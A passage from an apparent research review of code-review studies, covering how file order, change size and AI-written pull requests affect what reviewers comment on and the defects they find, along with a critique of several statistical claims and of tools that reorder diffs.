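(0.351 − 0.575)² / (0.575 × 0.425) ≈ 0.205,

so no more than about 33,000 files, or 4% of the sample, can belong to groups with a rate that low. Ten thousand ten-file changes, with a third of their files changed again, would use up the entire allowance. For comparison, the data contain about 15,000 changes for each size from six to nine files. Unless ten-file changes are surprisingly rare, then, changes of nine or eleven files cannot have rates anywhere near 35%. It is hard to think of a reason why reviewers would be so much better at ten files than at nine.

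Routine updates in a single project could produce such a dip. For example, a script might update the version number in the same ten source files every day, with a maintainer approving each update. The next change to each file would nearly always be another version update, so nearly all the files would count as clean. If other ten-file changes had a typical rate of 58%, about 13,000 such files would lower the average to 35%. One project would reach that number with 1,300 daily updates, in under four years. Nobody has shown that this happened, but recalculating the rate with each project left out in turn would reveal whether it did.

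The rate may be high for the smallest changes because of the code they touch, not because reviewers lack context. A change of two files is often a bug fix with its test, and code that has just needed a fix is more likely than most to need another. The finding doesn't contradict the jEdit experiment, because the repository data cannot separate how many defects a file had to begin with from how many the reviewers missed.

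### The same comments over more files

Rahman and colleagues also modeled which files receive comments, using a hurdle model of the same two-part kind as Fregnan and colleagues. If *p* is the probability that a file gets at least one comment, the first part is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + 0.156 × latent bug − 0.0915 × files in the change,

where "latent bug" is 1 if the file's next change was a bug fix and 0 if not. Each additional file in the change multiplies the odds of a comment on any given file by e^(−0.0915), or 0.913, which is a cut of 8.7%. This figure is about how many files the whole change has. It is separate from the 16% fall in comments for each step down the list in *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*.

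The cuts compound. Going from 5 files to 20 adds 15 files and multiplies the odds by 0.913 fifteen times over, or about 0.25. For a file that starts with a 30% chance of a comment:

| | 5 files in the change | 20 files in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a comment on a given file | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Probability of a comment | 30% | 10% |
| Average number of files with a comment | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The researchers call this fall from 30% to 10% dilution of attention, but in this example the reviewer writes about the same number of comments on 20 files as on 5. The last row shows that the number of files with a comment rises slightly, from one and a half to two. In the second part of the model, files that do receive comments get 1.7% fewer of them for each additional file in the change, or 23% fewer over 15 files. These two effects roughly cancel out, so each file's chance of a comment falls simply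 because there are more files to share the comments.

Whether anything is lost depends on how much there was to comment on in the other 15 files. Defects per thousand lines had the same ambiguity in the Cisco study. The ambiguity can't be resolved from the model because it leaves out the number of lines changed in each file, which Fregnan and colleagues had included.

The model also leaves out the type of file. In *Code Review of Build File Changes*, a message to the developers of Qt, an application framework, Nejati (2022) reported that build files, which tell the computer how to assemble a program, were two to four times less likely to get comments than source code or tests. The finding came from over seven million file changes. If large changes contain a greater share of build files, that alone would lower the average. Bacchelli lists the number of participants as another possible confounder,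 which the model also omits.

For changes of 30 files the formula gives a 4% chance, or an average of 1.25 files with a comment, so the total eventually falls. But the model assumes that each additional file cuts the chance by the same proportion, and the fall for large changes may come from that assumption. Other evidence suggests that the total can rise with size. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Beller and colleagues found in 2014 that tasks that altered more files and more code led to more changes in response to review, though only in one of the two projects they studied.

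### More comments, more later fixes

Files with a latent bug had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment than clean files. If 30% of the clean files got one, for example, about 33% of the latent-bug files did. Among files with comments, those with a latent bug had 6% more comments. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". If anything, reviewers paid more visible attention to the files that later needed fixing, so a lot of discussion about a file doesn't mean it is free of bugs.

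In their discussion, they go further and say that early files, which attract more comments, are also disproportionately associated with latent bugs. Their own results by file position contradict this, because the first file's rate is 56.7%, slightly below the overall 57.5%.

As for the gap itself, risky files may simply attract both comments and later fixes. A reviewer who sees a complicated calculation in a file that has broken before will probably have something to say about it, and that file is also likelier to break again. Comments could then be preventing a good many bugs without this showing in the totals. Suppose there are 100 risky files and 100 ordinary ones, and a comment lowers the chance of a later fix in both groups:

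| | Risky files | Ordinary files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| … of which later fixed | 30 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 32 (53%) |
| Without a comment | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| … of which later fixed | 40 (80%) | 27 (30%) | 67 (48%) |

Within each group, files with comments have fewer bugs fixed after merging than files without, but they have more when the groups are combined because most of them are risky files. The hurdle model does not include a file's complexity or earlier bugs, so it cannot distinguish this situation from one in which comments have no effect.

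Some review comments may cause the later fix. When a reviewer points out a problem and the author promises to fix it in a separate pull request, the file's next change is a bug fix, and the method wrongly counts the problem as a defect the reviewer missed.

Research from the previous decade controlled for some of these differences and found the opposite relationship. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied two releases of Qt and one each of VTK and ITK, which are toolkits for graphics and image analysis. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each directory, rather than each file, during the six months after a release. Their models controlled for the directory's size, its earlier defects, how much its code had changed and how many people had worked on it.

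Higher review coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, was significantly linked to fewer defects in two of the four releases. To study review quality, the researchers then kept only directories in which every change had been reviewed. This ruled out VTK, which had only eight such directories. In all three remaining releases, directories had more defects when more of their changes passed review without discussion. Hasty approval, at more than 200 lines an hour, was significantly linked to defects in only one of the three.

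McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive defect prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of a tenth of a defect appears as one. Their estimate that a typical directory in Qt 5.0 will have at least one defect once coverage falls below 60% should therefore be read with some caution. The difference is smaller in the raw counts for that release, where 222 of the 1,201 directories with full coverage had a defect (18%), compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%).

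The relationship has not proved reliable. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the Qt data, which McIntosh supplied, and applied the same method to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. The review measures that mattered varied with the release and with the other variables in the model. Leaving out all the review measures hardly affected how well the models fit. For Qt 5.0, the share of variation explained fell from 62% to 61%. The most dependable predictors were a directory's earlier defects, its size and the number of people who had worked on it. McIntosh told them that he did not expect review measures to outweigh these predictors.

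The Chrome data also show that a simple count of review activity can be misleading. In one release, directories with 36 or more reviews had an estimated 70% chance of a defect after release, compared with 18% for those with fewer than ten. Frequent changes lead to both more reviews and more bugs, so the reviews are unlikely to have caused the defects. Krutauz and colleagues also suggest that code with a history of defects probably gets closer scrutiny, which the rival explanation of the attention-effectiveness gap depends on.

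*Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015), however, examined 11,736 reviews in Qt and found that files with past defects tended to get less rigorous reviews than clean files, as did files that later turned out to be defective. If reviewers on GitHub also give risky files less rigorous reviews, the rival explanation fails, and the additional comments on latent-bug files must come from something else, such as problems that authors promise to fix later.

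## Other orders: largest change first, tests first, likely trouble first

In alphabetical order, file names determine which files a reviewer reaches last. Researchers have compared this order with lists that begin with the largest edits, the tests, or the files most likely to need work. Most of them measured comments. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) instead seeded problems in the code and counted those that reviewers found. The order affected which problems reviewers found more than how many they found.

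The orders can differ a lot. Suppose the gift-card change has 240 lines: 120 in the new gift-card file, 60 in its test, 30 in the refund file, 25 in the checkout file and 5 in the settings file.

| Place | Alphabetical | Largest first | Tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `api/checkout.py` | `payments/giftcard.py` | `tests/test_giftcard.py` |
| 2 | `config.yaml` | `tests/test_giftcard.py` | `api/checkout.py` |
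| 3 | `payments/giftcard.py` | `payments/refund.py` | `config.yaml` |
| 4 | `payments/refund.py` | `api/checkout.py` | `payments/giftcard.py` |
| 5 | `tests/test_giftcard.py` | `config.yaml` | `payments/refund.py` |

Sorting by size brings the gift-card file to the top but puts the test between it and the refund file, separating the two halves of the cents-and-euros mistake. Putting tests first keeps the halves together, but at the bottom of the list.

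### Largest change first

Bagirov and colleagues at the software company JetBrains studied reviews of its programming environment, IntelliJ IDEA. They started with 51,566 reviews from January 2020 to February 2023 and kept the 9,475 that covered several files and had comments on at least one of them. The average change had about 15 files, of which fewer than two received comments. The correlation between a file's relative position and its share of the comments was −0.121, weaker than the −0.203 that Fregnan and colleagues found in open-source projects.

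The researchers then scored three orders by how near the top they put the files with comments. Their first score is the mean reciprocal rank. The reciprocal rank of a review is 1 divided by the position of the first file with a comment. In the gift-card review, the only comment was on `payments/giftcard.py`. That file is third in alphabetical order, for a score of 1/3, and first when the largest file leads, for a score of 1. In a random order it is equally likely to be in any of the five places, so the expected score is

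(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46.

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all reviews. It depends mostly on the top of the list, since moving the first commented file from second place to first adds 0.5 to a review's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

| | Random | Alphabetical | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.560 |
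| Discounted gain (nDCG) | 0.607 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Precision in the first ten files | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.283 |

The second score, nDCG, gives credit for every commented file, with less credit for files further down the list, and divides the total by the highest possible total. The third is the share of the first ten files that have comments. It can vary only a little between orders, because it is the same for every order when a change has ten files or fewer.

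Largest-first order did better than alphabetical order on the first two scores, and the differences were statistically significant but small (Cohen's *d* of 0.06 and 0.04). More importantly, the reviewers had all worked from alphabetical lists, and Bagirov and colleagues computed the scores for the other two orders afterwards. The scores therefore show where the commented files would have been in another list, but not what reviewers would have done with that list.

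Alphabetical order's lead over random order could arise because reviewers comment more on the files they see first, or because test files come late in the alphabetical list and attract few comments wherever they appear. An even simpler explanation for the lead of largest-first order is that a long diff has more lines to comment on. If reviewers commented on one line in every hundred, regardless of the file, the largest files would still get the most comments, and an order that put them first would score well. On the other hand, Bagirov and colleagues point out that the comments in their data come from reviewers who saw alphabetical lists, which favors alphabetical order and may hide some of the benefit of sorting by size.

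The scores also count a file as problematic only if it received comments, so an order gets no credit for putting a file with an unnoticed bug where someone might have seen the bug. The researchers came closest to measuring missed problems in 235 reviews where a file was in the change from early on but received its first comment only in a later round. For these files, the mean reciprocal rank was nearly the same in alphabetical order (0.364) and largest-first order (0.370). It improved clearly only for files written in Kotlin, from 0.448 to 0.538, and barely changed for Java files.

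### The orders reviewers choose for themselves

Reviewers don't have to follow the list, so another source of evidence is what they do when they depart from it. Of the 23,241 reviews that Bouraffa and colleagues traced, 10,377 (44.6%) departed from alphabetical order. The researchers checked whether these out-of-order reviews followed some other rule:

| Rule | Reviews that followed it exactly |
|---|---|
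| Largest edits first | 20.6% |
| Files most similar to the pull request's title and description first | 17.6% |
| Tests first | 29% of those involving both tests and production code |

Some of these matches must be coincidences, and Bouraffa and colleagues did not calculate how many to expect. Suppose a reviewer comments on `b.py` and then on `a.py`, for reasons unrelated to size. About half the time, `b.py` will have the larger edit and the review will count as largest first. With three files, an arbitrary sequence matches the order of size one time in six. Most of the reviews that matched had comments on only a few files, and matches became rare as the number of files grew. Coincidence could account for much of the 20.6%, and possibly all of it.

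The figure for tests is also biased, because selecting reviews that depart from alphabetical order favors those that start with tests. Tests sort late, so a reviewer who comments on one production file and its test out of alphabetical order has probably started with the test. Even so, in reviews with comments on three or more files, comment order correlated negatively with tests-first order, so reviewers more often began with production code.

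Reviewers kept closer to alphabetical order in longer reviews. Among out-of-order reviews, 77% of those with comments on three files did not begin with the alphabetically first of those files, compared with 49% of those with comments on ten files. With four or more files, the order of the comments correlated positively with alphabetical order.

Part of this trend comes from selecting only out-of-order reviews. A two-file review is out of order only if the files are reversed, which gives a correlation of −1, while a ten-file review counts as out of order after a single step back. If reviewers picked files at random, the average correlation in out-of-order reviews would rise from −1 towards zero as the number of files grew, but it would not go above zero. The positive correlations therefore suggest that reviewers mostly work down a long list, with occasional detours. Bouraffa and colleagues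 suggest that reviewers fall back on the default order when a review is large. If so, the default order matters most in the reviews where attention is most likely to run out.

Out-of-order reviewers also commented on a larger share of the files, 42.1% compared with 39.0%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers take this as a reason for tools to support reviewing files out of alphabetical order, but differences in thoroughness could produce the gap even if the order had no effect. Suppose reviewers have a 30% chance of going back up the list each time they move to another file to comment. Then 30% of those who comment on two files will be out of order, compared with 76% of those who comment on five files and so make four moves. The out-of-order group will therefore have a higher proportion of people who comment on many files, even though going back did not lead anyone to comment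 on more.

Comparing changes with the same number of files, as Bouraffa and colleagues also did, doesn't remove this problem, because some reviewers of a ten-file change comment on two files and others on eight. Thorough reviewers may also go back to check one file against another. The number of comments could also explain why out-of-order reviews made up only 36% of approvals. The researchers suggest that out-of-order reviewers were more critical, but someone who approves a change at once usually has fewer comments to make, and so fewer chances to make them out of order.

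### Tests first

Unlike sorting by size, reviewing tests first shows reviewers what to look for in the code, because a test specifies what the code should do. Spadini and colleagues tested the practice in an online experiment with 92 developers, using two changes to JPacman, the arcade game that di Biase and colleagues also used. Spadini's team seeded the changes with bugs, such as a wrong boundary check, and maintainability issues, such as a misleading name or a function that does more than it should. They randomly assigned each review to show the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code.

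| Share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | |
| Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% | |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

(The paper puts the number of reviews at 154, but its breakdown by condition adds up to more than 180.)

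Participants who saw the tests first found far more of the bugs in tests and far fewer of the maintainability issues in production code (p < 0.01 for both). The groups did not differ significantly in how many production bugs or test maintainability issues they found, or in how long they took.

Showing the tests first mostly moved detection from one part of the change to another. In a change with one problem of each of the four kinds, reviewers who see the tests first would find an average of 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.94 problems, and those who see the production code first would find 0.84. Detection of test bugs rises by 23 percentage points, but the share of all problems found rises by only 2.5 percentage points, from 21% to 23.5%. The exact increase depends on the mix of problems, and a team that cares mainly about bugs would weigh them differently.

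The odds ratio has also caused confusion. Spadini and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.49 for finding a test bug with the tests first, but the coefficient in their regression is 1.179, which gives e^1.179, or 3.25. They seem to have used 1.25, the size of their coefficient for maintainability issues. In a talk published by Never Work in Theory, a website about software engineering research, Bacchelli described the published odds ratio as "250 percent more likely", but the probability of finding the bug rose by only about 135%, from 17% to 40%.

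Reviewers found almost as many of the production bugs when the production code came second. Bacchelli suggests that showing tests first may counteract a prejudice against them. Reviewers will probably read the production code wherever it is, because they consider it the real change, but may skim or skip tests that come last. If so, the order matters most for files that reviewers already tend to neglect.

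The effect may be smaller in an ordinary file list than in the experiment. Participants saw only the tests or only the production code at a time and had to press a button to switch, and the researchers could not be sure that everyone used it. In a normal diff, a reviewer who keeps scrolling will eventually reach the tests. Spadini and colleagues obtained very similar results when they analyzed only the code that participants saw first, but this doesn't show what would happen in a continuous list.

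The researchers also surveyed 103 other developers. Of these, 18% always or almost always start with the tests, and about 40% never or almost never do. The most common objection was that production code matters more. One respondent, who gets "more sloppy" as a review goes on, would rather be careful with the production file and sloppy with the test than the reverse. Others said they need to understand the code before they can judge whether its tests are adequate, or that the tests they see are too poor to explain anything. Those in favor mostly said that tests give a concise overview of what the code does. Six people said their choice depends on how well they know the code. The experiment deliberately used an unfamiliar game, so it could not show whether the best order differs for people who know the code well.

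### Likely trouble first

If attention fades during a review, the obvious remedy is to put the files that most need attention first. Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction and Its Impact*, first tested what would happen if a tool could identify those files perfectly. They took real changes of five files each from a large commercial project and used the original review records to find the "hot-spots", the files that a reviewer had commented on or the author had later revised. Then 29 developers from the project, none of whom had written or reviewed these changes, reviewed them again. Each developer was to review one change in alphabetical order and another with the hot-spots first, but not everyone finished both.

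| | Alphabetical | Hot-spots first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28 | 27 |
| Comments | 65 | 77 |
| Comments on the last two files | 25 | 9 |
| Files with comments | 44 | 43 |
| Hot-spots found, as a share of files with comments | 18 (41%) | 23 (53%) |
| Hot-spots found, as a share of all hot-spots | 18 of 88 (20%) | 23 of 80 (29%) |

Reviewers wrote 23% more comments per review when the hot-spots came first, in the same median time of 11.4 minutes. They did not comment on more files, but their comments more often matched a known problem. The order again seems mainly to have shifted reviewers' attention, this time to places where earlier reviewers or the author had found something to change.

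But the evidence is weak. Olewicki and colleagues do not report a significance test for the number of comments. A simple calculation that treats every comment as independent gives a p-value of about 0.2, and the two differences in hot-spots found give similar values. All three results come from the same reviews, so combining them does not strengthen the evidence. Even with perfect knowledge of where the trouble was, reviewers found fewer than a third of the hot-spots.

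Two features of the study may have reduced the benefit. About three-fifths of the files were hot-spots, so the alphabetical lists often began with one anyway. Reviewers also followed both lists loosely. If everyone had opened the files from top to bottom, the first file would have had an average rank of 1 and the fifth a rank of 5. In the hot-spots-first reviews, the averages were 2.26 and 3.30, and in the alphabetical reviews they were almost the same.

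The new order also caused some problems for reviewers. In three reviews, a participant commented that a C++ header file was missing, then found it further down the list and withdrew the comment. Two participants said something about the order felt wrong. Olewicki and colleagues concluded that some files need to stay together regardless of where problems are likely, which agrees with the first principle of Baum and colleagues' grouping theory.

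A real tool has to predict the hot-spots. Olewicki and colleagues trained models on past reviews from three open-source projects and two commercial ones, using the text of each edit, its size, and the history of the file, its author and its reviewers. They sorted the files by their predicted probability of being a hot-spot. In changes with ten or more files, the first half of the list contained 69–78% of the hot-spots that could fit there, compared with 51–68% in alphabetical order. No reviewer worked from these lists, as was also the case with the largest-first order at JetBrains. Measures of size were the most important features in the model, so its order probably has much in common with putting the largest edits first.

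The gain in defects found is likely to be modest even if the predictions work. For the larger changes in one commercial project, the model raised the share of hot-spots in the first half of the list from 54% to 71%, an increase of 17 points. Suppose that every hot-spot is a defect, and that reviewers find 57% of the defects in the first half and 40% of those in the second, as they did in the first and last files of the experiment with 106 developers. The share of defects they find would then rise from

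0.54 × 57% + 0.46 × 40% ≈ 49% to 0.71 × 57% + 0.29 × 40% ≈ 52%.

That is about three more defects found in every hundred, but the gain would be easy to lose. It would disappear if reviewers knew that the tool had ranked the later files as less important and their detection rate in those files fell from 40% to 30%.

These models can also reproduce the problem they are meant to solve. They learn from files that reviewers commented on, and the file list may have steered those reviewers towards the early files. If a project's reviewers have long neglected the folder `util`, its files will have few comments, so a model may learn that they rarely need attention and put them last again. Including revised files as hot-spots helps a little, because authors sometimes fix a file that nobody commented on, but it does not help with problems that everybody missed.

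### What developers want, and the case for the alphabet

Developers are dissatisfied with alphabetical order, but less so than the headline of the survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests. Of the 1,355 participants, 1,069 answered the question about whether the order was optimal: 576 (53.9%) considered it suboptimal, 384 (35.9%) were neutral and 109 (10.2%) called it optimal. Those who follow alphabetical order were about as likely to call it optimal as those who don't (9.9% and 10.3%). The researchers recruited mainly by email, with 6,157 messages delivered, and they acknowledge that people with strong opinions about review tools may have been more likely to reply.

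The critics mostly complained that the order doesn't match how they want to read. They would like to start with the main logic and follow its effects, but a list sorted by name may put the file containing that logic halfway down, among settings and tests. Some described commenting on a file and then finding that a later one made the comment irrelevant. Others said they are tired by the time they reach the end of the list.

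The most common reason for accepting alphabetical order, given in 293 responses, was that it is predictable. It matches the file list in many programming environments and makes a particular file easy to find again. One developer wrote that the order isn't optimal, but "at least it's predictable, so I know where to jump to". In another 203 responses, developers said that it is good enough for small or routine changes. Similarly, two of the developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed said they follow GitHub's order to be sure they cover every file, because jumping around could make them skip some.

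Predictability matters because reviewers use a file list to find files and check that none are left, as well as to decide what to read next. Alphabetical order works well for finding and checking. An order based on importance or meaning might help reviewers decide what to read next but make the other two tasks harder, as it did for the participants who thought the header file was missing. Both the benefit of predictability and the disadvantage of having an important file far down the list probably grow with the number of files.

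Developers most often said they would prefer files to follow their dependencies (489 responses) or to be grouped by module or purpose (452). Another 427 wanted links between related files, which would help in any order, and 405 wanted the most critical changes first. Only 20 mentioned sorting by size, and some of those wanted the smallest edits first, so hardly anyone asked for the order that Bagirov and colleagues tested. The most requested order resembles the "best" orders in the jEdit experiment, which did not significantly improve efficiency.

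About 63% of the respondents wanted to be able to customize the order, and 8% opposed it. Respondents were less sure that reviewing in their preferred order would improve their feedback. According to the researchers' statistical model, about 19% of reviewers would expect it to, 59% would say "maybe" and 22% would expect no improvement.

### Tools that reorder files

Several companies now offer something close to what these developers asked for. Most of the new tools use an AI model to group related edits, and they usually keep the alphabetical list as an option.

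Some review tools arrange the code so that each part comes before whatever builds on it. In an example from cubic's documentation, a change adds coupon codes to a web shop. The tool shows the coupon lookup and price calculation first, then the checkout interface that uses them, and finally the checkout page. CodeRabbit divides a pull request into groups of related work, called cohorts, and orders each group in layers, with foundations before the code that depends on them. It adds a summary of each part and sometimes a diagram. Each reviewer can choose whether to use this view, which CodeRabbit describes as in early access. For the gift-card change, this order would probably begin with the gift-card file and continue with the refund code, so the reviewer would see the two halves of the mistake one after the other.

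Other tools order changes by importance. Sourcegraph's *Guided diff tour now in Beta* describes a reading path that begins with the files the tool ranks as most important and then groups the rest. The AI Assistant from JetBrains sorts edits into high, medium and low impact. Large refactorings and logic changes count as high impact, and typo fixes and reformatting as low. Amp's *Intelligently Ordered Diffs* describes a button that switches between alphabetical order and one that starts with the files that best explain the change. If the code changes during the review, Amp shows a blue dot and reorders the list only when the reviewer clicks. This preserves some of the predictability that supporters of alphabetical order value.

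Amp also puts tests and generated code below the important files and shows them in muted colors. This may suit reviewers who consider tests secondary, but the experiment by Spadini and colleagues suggests that it could lead them to miss more bugs in the tests. Participants who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the production code first, even though nobody had told them that the tests mattered less.

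A third approach is to group edits by purpose. GitHub says Copilot's groups can include refactoring, configuration updates and test improvements. Devin Review, from the AI company Cognition, also groups related edits. Cognition argues that large pull requests are hard to review because a diff's structure rarely matches that of the work. According to its documentation, Devin Review also shows explanations beside the diff and lists possible bugs for the reviewer to check against the code. Cognition reports that the tool checks hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day.

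The companies claim similar benefits. GitHub promises faster reviews and more confidence. CodeRabbit says large pull requests wait for days, and senior engineers approve them without reading them properly, because it takes so much effort to reconstruct a change from an alphabetical list. These claims are plausible and match what developers said in the survey. But none of the companies appears to have published a comparison of how many defects reviewers find with its order and with the alphabetical one. Greater confidence doesn't show that reviewers find more defects, since a reviewer can feel more confident after reading a clear explanation and still miss the bug.

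Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of the order from the effects of the tool's other features. If reviewers found more defects with Devin Review, the cause might be the grouping, the explanations or the list of possible bugs. Amp's button would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could seed defects in a set of changes, randomly assign reviewers to one of the two orders, and count the defects they find in each file, including the muted tests at the bottom.

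## Human review of long AI-written changes

AI coding agents have given reviewers more code to read. Some companies now get larger changes, while others mainly get more of them. The experiments on change size and file position apply most directly to larger changes, because a reviewer who gets three 80-line changes instead of two has more work but doesn't face a longer list of files in each change.

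### Size, number and review time

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines per change merged by a person rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. It attributes over 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1 times as much code. If review load grew in proportion, someone who used to review 2,000 lines a month would now have about 6,200 to review, which at 400 lines an hour would take more than 15 hours instead of five. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

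In a broader sample of companies, by contrast, pull requests seem to have grown little in size after firms adopted AI agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms before and after adoption, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened anyway. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, adoption raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The November version covers 655 firms and uses data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives that version's estimates as 44% more lines and 35.7% more pull requests, or roughly 6% more lines per pull request. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the August version found no significant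 change in pull request size.

Three other sources compare change sizes directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company whose management told developers to double their output. The other two, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* and Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, come from companies that sell software for measuring developers' work.

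| Comparison | Lines per change |
|---|---|
| Meta, one year to the next | 106% more |
| 655 firms, after adopting AI agents | about 6% more (implied) |
| Company with the doubling target, AI-authored against other changes | median of 66 against 41 |
| DX, June 2026 against July 2025 | median of 72 against 44 |
| Jellyfish, AI-assisted against other changes | 18% more |

(DX describes its increase as "nearly doubled", but it is 64%.)

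Even the larger medians are well under Cohen's limit of 200 lines, so the typical AI-written change in these data is not long. The jEdit experiment gives reason to worry about the longest changes, but a median doesn't show how long those are. An average like Meta's does include them, but it can double either because every change has grown or because a few have become very long.

Review has also slowed down, but this isn't evidence that changes have grown larger. Woodruff reports that in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%, although pull requests had hardly grown. At the company with the doubling target, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge, even after the researchers controlled for author, month and size. Before agents were common, *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*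 (2022) found that small changes did not merge any faster than large ones.

Reviews may take longer because changes wait in a queue, the code needs more repair, or the rules have become stricter. Chen and Stratton's data contain some sign of each. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests whose reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled from 13% in the August version. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated code had caused outages, a new rule required a senior colleague to approve it.

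These firms also assign more people to review. Woodruff reports an estimated 43% rise in review labor, almost exactly the rise in lines of code. Both estimates are uncertain, so the close match is probably chance, but it suggests that the average firm in this sample still spends about as much effort on each line as before. Meta's developers would have to triple their reviewing hours to do the same.

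### Who reviews agents' changes on GitHub

Coding agents are common in public projects too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on more than 120,000 repositories, that 22% to 29% had adopted them by February 2026.

At first sight, people hardly review what these agents submit. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% had some human participation. But the picture changes when human-written pull requests from the same projects stand beside them:

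| | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews from AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviews from people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviews from people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in almost the same share of both. The share with no review is 61% in the full sample but 29% in the projects that allow a comparison, so the result depends heavily on which projects are included. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) similarly found that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve.

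About 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Without those instructions and commands to other automated tools, Duma and colleagues' counts work out to 1.4 comments per agent-written change in which a person took part, and 2.4 per human-written one.

The 40% drop in comments does not necessarily mean a 40% drop in scrutiny. A maintainer can read a change closely without leaving any record, and someone who tells an agent to fix the rounding in the refund code has evidently read that code. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which don't show close review. The researchers also did not control for the size of the changes.

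Comments per line are also hard to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines, which it interprets as a sign of reduced attention. This ratio has the same weakness as defects per thousand lines in the Cisco study. If an agent uses 150 lines for a job that a person would do in 100, the ratio falls by a third even when the reviewer makes the same comments. The analysis also found that AI-assisted pull requests were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain the gap.

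### Rationing attention within a change

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers how they handle these changes. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Only 9% of the people they emailed gave usable answers, and each question went to only some of those respondents, but this is still a large sample of people who review code for a living.

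| Experience in review | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

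Reviewers say that changes are larger and that they read them less deeply. But respondents who said inadequate descriptions had become rarer far outnumbered those who said they had become more common, presumably because AI tools write descriptions readily.

Reviewers cope by rationing their attention. Asked what they now do more than before, 57% said they choose which parts of a change to focus on, about 36% said they judge a change's risk to decide how much attention it deserves, and 34% said they set aside more time for reviewing. Most (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

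This selective reading could weaken the position effect. A reviewer who goes straight to the refund code because refunds are risky isn't following the alphabetical file order. But before opening a file, a reviewer can judge its risk only from its name, its size, the description and perhaps an AI summary. The file that handles refunds in the gift-card change is obviously important, but in a list of 60 files, the one that matters might have an uninformative name like `helpers.py`.

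Another 38% said they had become more selective in their comments and skipped minor issues. This is a further reason not to treat a drop in comments as proof that people read less. They may notice a misleading variable name and decide it isn't worth mentioning.

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing and 93% had seen an AI tool comment on changes they reviewed. Of those asked about the quality of their reviews, 78% said AI had improved it and 4% said AI had lowered it, while 68% said AI had made them faster. However, Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI review or saw its comments, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of changes. People who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty.

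AI review probably didn't cause that difficulty. One interviewee had built a review agent because reading changes could have taken eight hours a day, and people in that position will both use more AI and struggle more. The result also can't show that AI review fails to help, because these reviewers might struggle even more without it. It does show that a company can give nearly everyone these tools and still have reviewers who can't keep up.

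### From human-written changes to AI-written ones

Duma and colleagues counted reviews and comments, and Newman and colleagues collected experiences and opinions. Neither team planted defects in AI-written changes to measure how many of the defects reviewers found. Applying the earlier experiments to such changes therefore requires an argument, and some of its steps are better supported than others.

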